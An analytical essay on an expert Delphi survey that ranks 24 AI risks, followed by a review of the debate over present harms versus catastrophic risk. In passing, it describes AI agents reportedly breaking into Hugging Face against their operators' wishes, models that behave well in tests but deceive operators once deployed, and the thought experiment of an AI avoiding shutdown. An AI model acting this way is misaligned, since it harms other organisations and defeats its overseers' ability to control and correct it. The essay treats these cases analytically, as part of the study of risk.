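A minister dividing one AI safety budget between biased hiring software and AI-assisted cyberattacks needs some view of how bad each is. The two are hard to compare because one harm is counted in rejected applicants and the other in cancelled operations and ransom payments. Most reviewers avoid the problem by describing each risk separately. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts instead rated 24 risks, including discrimination, unemployment and cyberattacks, on the same five-level scale.

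Their answers put the chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more for each of 18 of the 24 risks. How alarming that is depends heavily on the scale's definition of a catastrophe.

### The panel and the questions

The researchers, at MIT and the University of Queensland, sought participants with either at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory or a government agency, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI risk. They emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and posted an open sign-up form. They could track responses only for the emails and nominations. Through these, they invited 826 people, and 163 completed the survey.

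The panel came from 37 countries, but 167 of the 211 members whose region the researchers list were from North America or Europe. Another 17 were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Universities employed 102 panellists, governments 12, and the companies that build the most advanced models only nine. The researchers warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do.

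The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could revise them in October and November. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

For the severity questions, experts rated only risks they said they knew about. The number with relevant expertise ranged from 163 for AI's lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm, with 100 for discrimination and 66 for inequality and unemployment. This restriction keeps out uninformed guesses, but someone who has spent ten years studying cyberattacks may take them more seriously than other people would.

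MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the wording of the main question, which asks how likely each level of harm from a given risk is from 2025 to 2030. Experts divided 100 points among the five levels, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments take no measures against AI risks beyond their current ones. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

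### Ten kinds of harm, five levels

The scale covers physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. The table shows three of these ten categories.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias |
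| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale |

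If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it by the highest level that any of those harms reached. A risk that reaches level 4 in all ten areas therefore gets the same rating as a risk that reaches it in only one.

The rule also means that a catastrophe needn't kill anybody. A risk qualifies if it costs $100 billion or ends privacy worldwide, and "a 21.5% chance of catastrophe" includes these outcomes. The figure is easy to misread as a 21.5% chance of a million deaths because the researchers' short definition of a catastrophe begins with the million deaths.

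### What the experts answered

The table gives the panel's average answers for nine of the risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the researchers report them in the text.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
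| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% |
| Misaligned AI | 3.44 or less | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 3.44 or less | more than 11% | 11% |
| Discrimination | 3.44 or less | more than 5% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or misalignment. "Competitive dynamics" are races between companies or states.

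The researchers don't single out discrimination in their discussion, but their other results put its chance of catastrophe with mitigations between 5% and 10%. All 24 risks kept at least a 5% chance with mitigations, and discrimination isn't among the five that stayed above 10%. Inequality and unemployment is one of those five, at 11%, and its figure without mitigations must be higher. The figures of 17% for environmental harm and 7% for false information come from a trade-press article, PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. They deserve some caution because the article also names the wrong risk as the experts' top concern.

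The confidence intervals show how much the average might have changed if the researchers had recruited different but similar experts. They overlap so much that the order of the leading risks is uncertain. They don't show how far the whole panel might be from the truth, and recruiting more experts with the same blind spot would narrow the intervals without making the average more accurate.

The percentages are average points, not shares of votes. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings*, the project's page of charts, describes one chart as showing "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", but experts could spread their points instead of choosing one outcome. An average of 20% could mean that everybody gave catastrophe 20 points, or that a fifth of the panel gave it 100 and the rest gave it none. The average wouldn't show that the second panel was deeply divided. For governance failure, meaning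 regulation that can't keep up with AI, one expert who explained their rating gave catastrophe 40 points, while the panel's average was about 14.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cautions that its figures summarise what experts believe rather than measured frequencies. It also notes that the 10% line is only a reference point, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The paper adds that its categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

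The researchers also did not ask how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. That probability can't be calculated from the estimates for the 18 risks alone, because it depends on how correlated the risks are, and the survey contains no information about that. With a 10% chance for each risk, for example, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were all independent, but only 10% if they were all descriptions of the same event.

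### How the mean score works

To rank the risks, the researchers turned each spread of points into one number. They multiplied each level by its probability and added up the results. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* works through an example with 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

The calculation is simple, but it treats the step from level 4 to level 5 as equal to the step from level 1 to level 2. For example, a hypothetical risk that is certain to cause level 3 harm averages 3.0, and so does one with an even chance of causing level 1 or level 5 harm. By the scale's casualty figures, the first harms at most 99 people, while the second has a 50% chance of killing more than a million, so its expected death toll is at least 500,000.

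With money, for example, this happens because each level of loss is roughly a hundred times the one below it, so averaging the levels is similar to averaging the number of zeros. A loss of $1,000 has three zeros and a loss of $100 billion has eleven, so the average is seven zeros, or $10 million, in the middle of level 3. But an even chance of losing $1,000 or $100 billion is an expected loss of about $50 billion, 5,000 times as much.

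Real answers can differ in the same way. One panellist, writing about misaligned AI, thought the outcome might be close to all or nothing with a single superintelligent system, but expected many smaller harms from many narrow AI agents, each pursuing its own small target. The two scenarios could have the same mean score, but a government would prepare for them quite differently.

The flaw affects the published ranking, where similar means hide a large difference in the estimated chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and false information have nearly the same mean, 3.49 and 3.44, but the panel thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to end in catastrophe, at 21.5% against 12.8%. False information offsets this with slightly worse non-catastrophic outcomes, which average about 3.2, against 3.1 for dangerous capabilities.

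Similarly, one expert gave discrimination 70 points at level 3, 30 at level 4 and none for catastrophe. That answer has a mean of 3.3, not far below the highest panel average, even though it gives catastrophe no chance. People who worry about present harms might prefer the mean for this reason, while people who worry about extinction will prefer the catastrophe column. The researchers collected the full spread of answers, so nobody has to rely on either number alone.

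### A hundred billion dollars and a million deaths

The scale puts a loss of $100 billion at the same level as a million deaths, which implies a value of $100,000 per life. If a life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The mismatch is smaller lower on the scale. Level 4 starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, and at $10 million per life, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, ten times the financial threshold.

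The scale's descriptions of financial loss don't match its dollar figures either. It describes level 5 as "economic collapse", but the figure for that level, $100 billion, is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. An expert going by the figure would use level 5 for a very bad year of cybercrime, even though the description suggests something like a global depression.

The threshold was originally even lower, at $10 billion. The researchers raised it to $100 billion after a trial run, in which six experts talked through their answers aloud, showed that some risks already cost more than $10 billion every year. But they left the top of level 4 at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. The researchers acknowledge this gap, which also appears in the scale for property damage. One panellist asked which category to pick for a loss in that range. Nobody knows how many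 experts rounded such losses up, which would have raised the estimated chance of catastrophe.

The question also left experts to decide whether to add up losses over the five years. At least one did, commenting on scams and cyberattacks that AI-assisted fraud has already passed a catastrophic threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion divided by five. On that reading, a catastrophe from fraud is nearly certain. An expert who pictured a single disaster would give the same risk a much lower probability, even if the two agreed on all the facts.

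Experts could also choose whether to count all the harm that involves AI or only the harm it adds compared with the alternative, and the choice changes the answer. One gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants and die waiting. The expert suggested that the formula might cause dozens to hundreds of deaths a year, but asked whether that is the right figure if the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance wouldn't cover.

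Some harms reach level 5 much more easily than others, which affects how present harms compare with catastrophes. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each are out of work for a year, the loss is $100 billion. That counts as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole is flourishing. The level 5 entry for discrimination is "systemic oppression at global scale", and the scale classes even systemic discrimination as "minor", the same level as injuries without loss of life.

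An expert could still rate discrimination at level 5 because of its financial cost. One expert doubted that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of biased models below $20 billion a year. But an expert who looked mainly at the entry for differential treatment would rarely rate discrimination that high. So when inequality and unemployment ranks above discrimination, the scale is probably part of the reason.

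The distortion doesn't always run in the same direction. The researchers suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they also put at level 5, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say that fixing such mismatches would take a separate Delphi study just to agree on the scale. Such a study would probably help, but how to weigh the loss of democracy against deaths would still be a value judgment.

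### What mitigations changed

Experts expected every risk to become less severe under pragmatic mitigations, with mean scores falling by 0.36 to 0.53. Their estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, nine for weapons and cyberattacks, and eight for misaligned AI.

Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. The list combines potential catastrophes, such as weapons, with present harms, which are usually treated separately. People are already losing work to AI, and data centres already use a great deal of electricity. The experts' comments suggest why they included both. They described inequality as deeply rooted in the economy and noted that the companies developing AI are also the best placed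 to profit from it, problems that a safety filter on a chatbot doesn't address.

Environmental harm and competitive dynamics both started at around 17%. With mitigations, competitive dynamics fell by more than half, to 7%, while environmental harm fell by less than a third, to 12%. Perhaps experts think a modest agreement between companies could ease competition, but no cheap measure would cut the electricity data centres need. However, the environmental figures come from the smallest group of experts, so a few people with strong views could have shifted them.

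The researchers offer three explanations for the larger falls. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, they may know of measures already under way, or the risks that started high may have had further to fall. The survey results don't show which explanation is right. They also don't show which measures would work, because the researchers described the mitigated scenario in one sentence, worried that more detail would push experts towards particular numbers. One expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a system of licences.

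The panel rated every risk lower in the scenario with precautions. This is unsurprising, because the same people rated both scenarios and few would say that sensible precautions make things worse. One panellist noticed that the expected improvement in one case was about five points, and asked how much of this was just a habit of adjusting by round numbers. The lower ratings are good evidence that the panel thinks precautions help, but only weak evidence of how much.

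### Why overreliance worries people more than its score suggests

The researchers also asked all 272 experts to pick up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Although they all work on AI risk, the experts didn't agree on which risk is the most worrying. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by power centralization at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have been chosen by about 12.5%, so even the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as expected by chance.

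These choices only partly match the severity scores. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest mean severity but wasn't among the five most common concerns. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth by severity.

Part of the gap may arise because everyone could name any risk as a concern, but only people with relevant knowledge rated its severity. People who have never studied a risk may name it because it is often in the news.

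Overreliance also doesn't fit the severity scale well, because none of its ten areas covers the loss of judgement, skill or friendships. A student who can no longer write an essay without help, for example, hasn't been injured or lost money. Deaths linked to chatbots fit the scale, but they are only the most extreme part of the problem.

Some experts also had a different question in mind when they named their concerns. One deliberately left out likely risks that governments and companies will probably bring under control, such as leaks of private data, and chose overreliance because it grows quietly and is hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. Neither quality counts towards a severity score for the next five years. An official who uses only the scores will therefore tend to miss slow harms, as will one who uses only incident counts, though for a different reason.

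### Whether a 10% chance is tolerable

The researchers argue that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and that this would probably trigger mandatory precautions. They cite two documents in support, both from US agencies that manage dams.

The claim has become stronger as it has been repeated. "Many" frameworks become "most" in the paper's own conclusion and in its public summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. MIT Sloan, in a heading, called catastrophic AI risks "far above standard tolerability thresholds". PPC Land changed mandatory mitigation at that level to "legally required". No law sets such a threshold for AI in general, and guidance for dams can't create one.

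The comparison with dams is useful only if the AI catastrophe is of the same kind. An engineer assessing a dam can study the concrete and the flood records, and the main danger is that people downstream will drown. For AI, the probability of catastrophe is an average of opinions, and the harm might be financial.

If experts had a million deaths in mind, the researchers' conclusion holds even if the true chance is a hundred times lower than the panel's 10%. It is hard to imagine a regulator accepting a dam with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people within five years. If experts had in mind $100 billion of fraud, spread across the world and over several years, the conclusion is much less obvious. Societies already tolerate, perhaps wrongly, cybercrime that costs more than $10 billion a year rather than shut down the internet.

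The survey doesn't record which kind of harm each expert had in mind when assigning points to level 5. Asking them would have lengthened the questionnaire only slightly and made the answers far more useful. Without that information, the tolerability argument is strongest for weapons, where mass death is the obvious worst case, and weakest for unemployment and scams.

### Comparisons with other forecasts

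Most earlier surveys asked about the danger from AI as a whole, so they offer little to compare with the ratings of individual risks. The best-known earlier exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose results came out in 2023. The Delphi researchers cite an estimate from it of roughly 3% for human extinction from AI this century. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the participants answered before anyone had seen today's AI agents.

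For events by 2030, forecasts from such tournaments ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the 21.5% that the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities. But the tournaments defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's threshold is one million deaths or any of nine other kinds of disaster, so two people with the same beliefs about the future could easily give these different answers.

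The researchers find more support on forecasting websites, whose estimates they call broadly consistent with their own "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, under which 2% and 20% would count as consistent. Their example, from the site Metaculus, also covers a different event, AI causing 1,000 deaths or a loss of $200 billion. That is a thousandth of the deaths in the Delphi study's definition of catastrophe, but twice the financial loss. The comparison suggests only that the panel's answers aren't wildly out of line with other forecasts.

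A better-documented reason to suspect that the Delphi figures are too high is that, in long-range forecasting exercises, specialists have often given much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The researchers accept this, but they chose specialists anyway because someone who has never worked on AI would struggle to tell misaligned AI from dangerous capabilities, let alone estimate the harm from each.

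A good record shows that a forecaster doesn't exaggerate, but nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Specialists know more about how things could go wrong, but that knowledge may also make disaster easier for them to imagine. A sensible reader would probably lower the specialists' numbers somewhat, without treating the forecasters' numbers as the truth.

The answers are also a year old. The panel finished in November 2025, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before any model had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's test networks. The same experts might well give higher figures for cyberattacks today. The researchers recommend repeating such surveys as AI improves. Repeating them would at least show whether experts' opinions change in response to events.

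### What agreement among experts can show

Only some of this Delphi study's results can be called a consensus, although people often describe Delphi results that way because the method is supposed to bring experts closer together.

The researchers tested for consensus on two other questions: who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is most responsible for dealing with it. Experts answered on five-point scales, and the researchers counted a result as consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. By this test, experts agreed on many of the extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81% of the cases where they rated a group as extremely vulnerable to a risk, but on only 14% of those where they rated it as moderately vulnerable. They generally rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and gave the most responsibility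 to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

The researchers did not apply this test to severity, because experts had given a spread of points instead of a single answer. The headline figures are averages, and the researchers report that experts disagreed sharply over how much weight to give catastrophe. It would be wrong to say that experts agree on a 10% chance for any of the 18 risks.

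Even when experts agree, their answers aren't 272 independent pieces of evidence, because the experts read many of the same papers and, in later rounds, one another's comments. Anonymity helps because nobody has to contradict a famous professor in public, but a mistake in a widely read paper could still affect the whole panel. Agreement is most informative when people reach it from different evidence, for example when a security engineer and an economist independently expect the same kind of attack.

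Disagreement can be just as informative, because the comments show what the experts disagree about. Sometimes they disagree about facts. On misaligned AI, one expert doubted that current systems can form goals of their own. Another expected that by 2030 AI systems would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would be enough for a sustained attack on critical infrastructure. Time and better tests will settle much of that dispute.

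Other disputes are about values. One panellist compared the developer of a general-purpose model to a knife manufacturer, who shouldn't be held responsible for every stabbing. Another compared developers to social media platforms, and thought they should bear most of the blame for what people do with their products. The two can agree on exactly how a harm came about and still disagree about who should have prevented it.

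## Arguments over which harms come first

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, called this kind of dismissal "little short of reckless" in *Big bang, low bar*. Price objected that *Nature*'s editors had dismissed doomsday without anything like the certainty they would need to do so safely, but did not argue that doomsday is likely.

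A better severity scale wouldn't end this argument, because people who accept the same estimates can still disagree about how much it matters that a harm has identifiable victims, or that a disaster would leave no chance to try again. Other writers think it is a mistake to choose between present harms and catastrophe, either because present harms can grow into a catastrophe or because nobody knows the odds well enough to choose.

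### The case for present harms first

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Elon Musk. Gebru, Bender and two colleagues replied three days later. They had co-written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) they objected that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing.

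The people they had in mind were migrants who run into "digital border walls", workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies take for profit, and gig workers who can't pay their bills. They wrote that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media and answer for what their products produce. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks, but thought that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them.

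The case for putting present harms first is practical as well as moral. Officials can find the people who were hurt, ask them what happened, identify the company involved and check a year later whether a new rule helped. They can't do this for a disaster that hasn't happened. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that the unknowns multiply the further ahead anyone forecasts, until planning around the forecast becomes impractical. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* argues on grounds of fairness that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI is affecting now.

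This position has persisted through the events of 2026. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) complains that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the policy conversation in September, as they have at least once a year since the pause letter. The triggers this time were the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Also in September, President Trump told the United Nations that AI should be called "super intelligence". Sinha argues that both panic about rogue machines and utopian hype rest on broken metaphors that misdirect public concern.

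The best reply is that knowing a lot about a harm doesn't make it the most important one to prevent. A hospital that knows exactly how many patients slipped on its floors last year still pays for a backup generator. Present harms are also less clear-cut than the argument implies. Experiments on AI hiring tools have produced conflicting results even about which applicants lose out, and Workday denies in court that its software discriminates. By contrast, everybody knows whose agents were involved in the Hugging Face case.

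*Nature*'s editors also suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine suits technology companies, because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. That may be true, but companies can also profit from fear of a real danger. Price ignores attacks on motive unless they bear on whether the warning is credible. The stronger version of the complaint is that attention to catastrophe draws attention away from present harms, which researchers can test.

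### The case for catastrophe first

Price starts from the safety-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency departments follow this rule when they admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person having a heart attack would be much worse. Criminal courts take the opposite approach because they most want to avoid convicting an innocent person. Price takes both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everybody else, should consider the consequences of their errors. Price adds that when one error is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be unequal too.

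For AI, the more harmful error would be to dismiss a real danger to everybody alive. So Price thinks a scientist who says "don't worry" needs much stronger evidence than an equally distinguished one who says "this might happen". Some people find that unfair to the sceptic, but Price replies that they haven't understood the rule.

Price suggests that a technology that might threaten the whole species should meet at least the safety standard of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. By comparison, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches of the Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttle *Challenger* then exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Price calls the aviation standard very crude. It is also hard to apply to AI, because nobody can say whether the equivalent of a flight is a year,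 a new model or a single conversation. The unit matters because aviation, with about 100,000 flights a day, still has around three serious accidents a year.

Price considers two objections. The first is that engineers had evidence for their estimates about the shuttle, whereas estimates for AI are guesswork. Price sees only a difference of degree, because risk managers often have to work with rough, disputed judgements, and doing nothing is also a choice. The second is known as Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and promises to repay you a trillion times over. If tiny chances of huge outcomes always count, the stranger only has to keep raising the promise until you pay. Price accepts the logic but replies that people's estimates of the chance of AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is correct, but the estimates are opinions, so the strength of the reply depends on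 the judgement of the people who gave them.

This argument is a reason to address catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that catastrophe should come first. Price doesn't say it should, and recommends a single research community that deals with both kinds of risk. Giving catastrophe priority requires the further claim that there would be no second attempt. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others made that claim in *Science* in 2024, when they warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. Engineers made cars and aircraft safer by studying crashes, but nobody could learn from an AI catastrophe that left no survivors.

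In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) sets out the usual reasoning for why an AI system might destroy humanity. First, intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Second, some intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off, help with almost any goal. In a famous thought experiment, a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people) given the job of making paperclips removes humans because they might turn it off and because it can use their atoms.

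In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor answer that no organisation would give such a system power. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before it ran a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the subtler danger that a system might behave well in tests and badly once it has power, but they regard this as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's inner workings in a way that it can't examine theirs.

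The Hugging Face break-in partly supports each side. Narayanan and Kapoor expect bad behaviour to show up in tests, as it did here, but this test itself harmed another company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the break-in as the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI agent system planning and carrying out such an attack. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The break-in was far less serious than extinction, but it makes it harder to call AI systems that act against their operators' wishes "hypothetical", a word critics used freely in 2023.

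### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that AI-related accidents seriously injure 10,000 people every year, and that an AI catastrophe would seriously injure a million. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1% a year, its expected toll is also 10,000 a year:

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

So the catastrophe is a larger risk than the accidents if its probability is above the break-even point of 1%. Many people arguing about priorities then assume that the larger risk should automatically get the money.

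But a government buys reductions in risk. Suppose one programme would cut the accidents by a fifth, sparing 2,000 people a year, and another would lower the chance of the catastrophe from 1% to 0.9%, sparing 1,000 people in expectation. The accident programme would spare twice as many people, even though the two risks are the same size. If it cost $100 million and the catastrophe programme cost $20 million, however, the catastrophe programme would do more good per dollar, sparing 50 people for each million dollars compared with 20.

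Comparing the programmes by expected value leaves out a big difference between them. The accident programme spares about 2,000 people every year, while the catastrophe programme makes no difference in 999 years out of 1,000 and spares a million people in the remaining one.

**Irreversibility.** If society never recovers and the catastrophe injures a million people a year for 20 years, the toll becomes 20 million. The break-even probability falls to 0.05%, and the same small cut in risk spares 20,000 people in expectation, ten times as many as the accident programme. For extinction, there is no obvious number of years to use. Some philosophers count everyone who would otherwise have lived, which makes the total so large that almost any programme with almost any chance of success seems worthwhile. This is the problem of Pascal's mugging again, and it is a good reason to distrust the calculation.

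Irreversibility also makes it harder to learn whether a programme works. If the accident programme fails, next year's injuries will show it. If the catastrophe programme cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 90% to about 91%, so nobody could tell from ten quiet years whether the programme had done anything.

**Fairness.** The sum so far counts every injury equally. Suppose most of the people in the accidents are warehouse workers who gain little from the AI that hurts them, and the catastrophe programme has improved and now spares 2,500 people. The catastrophe programme is then ahead on a plain count. If officials think people who already carry the burden deserve 50% more weight, the accident programme scores 3,000 and moves ahead. The evidence doesn't show whether the extra weight should be 50%, 10% or zero.

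People who put present harms first can fairly say that their critics have also chosen a weight, namely none. But the victims of a catastrophe would be just as real, and they can't campaign for themselves because nobody knows who they will be. Many of them might be the same warehouse workers.

Officials may have no idea whether the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01% or 5%. If the catastrophe programme cuts that risk by a tenth, it spares ten people on average in the first case and 5,000 in the second. The catastrophe and accident programmes spare the same number if the chance is 2%, so the right choice depends on a probability that nobody knows.

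In this example, officials who are unsure which of the two probabilities is right still have a reason to choose the catastrophe programme. If they think the two are equally likely, they should expect it to spare 2,505 people on average, more than the accident programme, because the higher probability accounts for most of that average. Price's reasoning is similar. Its weakness is that the officials have made up the assumption that the two probabilities are equally likely.

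### Present harms that build towards a catastrophe

If present harms make a catastrophe more likely, the two programmes don't really compete. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that tackling AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. In the example, an accident programme that also lowered the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.95% would be expected to spare another 500 people, bringing its total to 2,500.

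Kasirzadeh distinguishes two types of existential risk. The familiar type is decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system abruptly ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Accumulative risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

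The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance, such as a wave of faked videos before an election, starts in one place and spreads to others, for instance from politics to financial markets. Feedback then strengthens it, as when a government steps up surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Past some threshold, a disturbance that society would once have absorbed is enough to bring down systems that depend on one another.

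Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. People no longer trust what they see or the institutions that watch them. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments busy with their own crises can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

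The scenario shows why trust and stable jobs would matter in an emergency, but it is less convincing as proof that small harms are enough to cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could make a weakened society collapse. Simultaneous blackouts on three continents, however, would be a disaster even for a healthy one. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related criticism, that the account still relies heavily on attackers.

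Kasirzadeh also answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Today's world, Kasirzadeh argues, is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks travel fast, but not that a connected world can't recover, since most of the systems it disrupted recovered within a few years.

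Another worry is that the idea stretches the term "existential risk" to cover nearly everything. Bad schools and corrupt courts also weaken a society, and if every such problem is an existential risk, the term no longer helps anyone set priorities. Kasirzadeh limits the claim to critically significant social risks and accepts that some have no existential implications, but leaves open where the thresholds lie. Without them, it's hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis. Kasirzadeh also offers a weaker reading, on which the harms add up to a catastrophe that society might survive. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a similar view, that such risks are unlikely to be existential but are still extremely serious. The weaker reading is enough for most decisions, because a government can justify protecting the power grid without proving that humanity would otherwise end.

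The argument may also help present victims less than it seems to, because it gives priority to harms that weaken something other people depend on, such as trust in elections. If a biased program rejects an older applicant, that rejection may never contribute to any collapse. The simplest reason to help the applicant is that the program treated them unfairly, and a defense based only on future catastrophe leaves that reason out.

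Harding and Kirk-Giannini connect the two kinds of harm without needing such a chain of causes, by pointing to research that addresses both. Watching what a model does may not reveal whether it is deceiving its operators. It may also miss some kinds of discrimination, if what makes a decision discriminatory is how the model reached it. Learning to read a model's internal workings could help with both problems. Governments therefore don't have to choose between the two kinds of harm when they fund this research, though the argument doesn't settle how they should divide the rest of their budgets.

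### Resilience when nobody knows the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents because there have been so many, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. For AI catastrophe there is no record of similar events and no exact model, so the estimates are personal judgements, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

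Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question. A 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

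"AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to electricity and the internet. On that view, entrenched discrimination, job losses and concentrated power become far more important than catastrophic risks. Because this view may be wrong, the paper favors policies that help, or at least do no harm, whether or not it is right. Its main recommendation is resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks and recover from them.

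To see the appeal, suppose a third programme, better emergency care, would spare 1,200 accident victims a year from serious injury, as well as 50,000 of the million people in a catastrophe. The table shows how many people each programme would spare a year, on average, at three probabilities of catastrophe.

| Programme | 0.01% a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
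| Lower chance of catastrophe (by a tenth) | 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Better emergency care | 1,205 | 1,700 | 3,700 |

Emergency care is never the best choice, but it never falls more than 1,300 people short of the best one, whereas the accident programme can fall 3,000 short and the catastrophe programme 1,990. Officials who can't estimate the probability might reasonably prefer emergency care. But if it spared only 200 accident victims a year, it could fall 2,300 short, and the case for it would mostly disappear.

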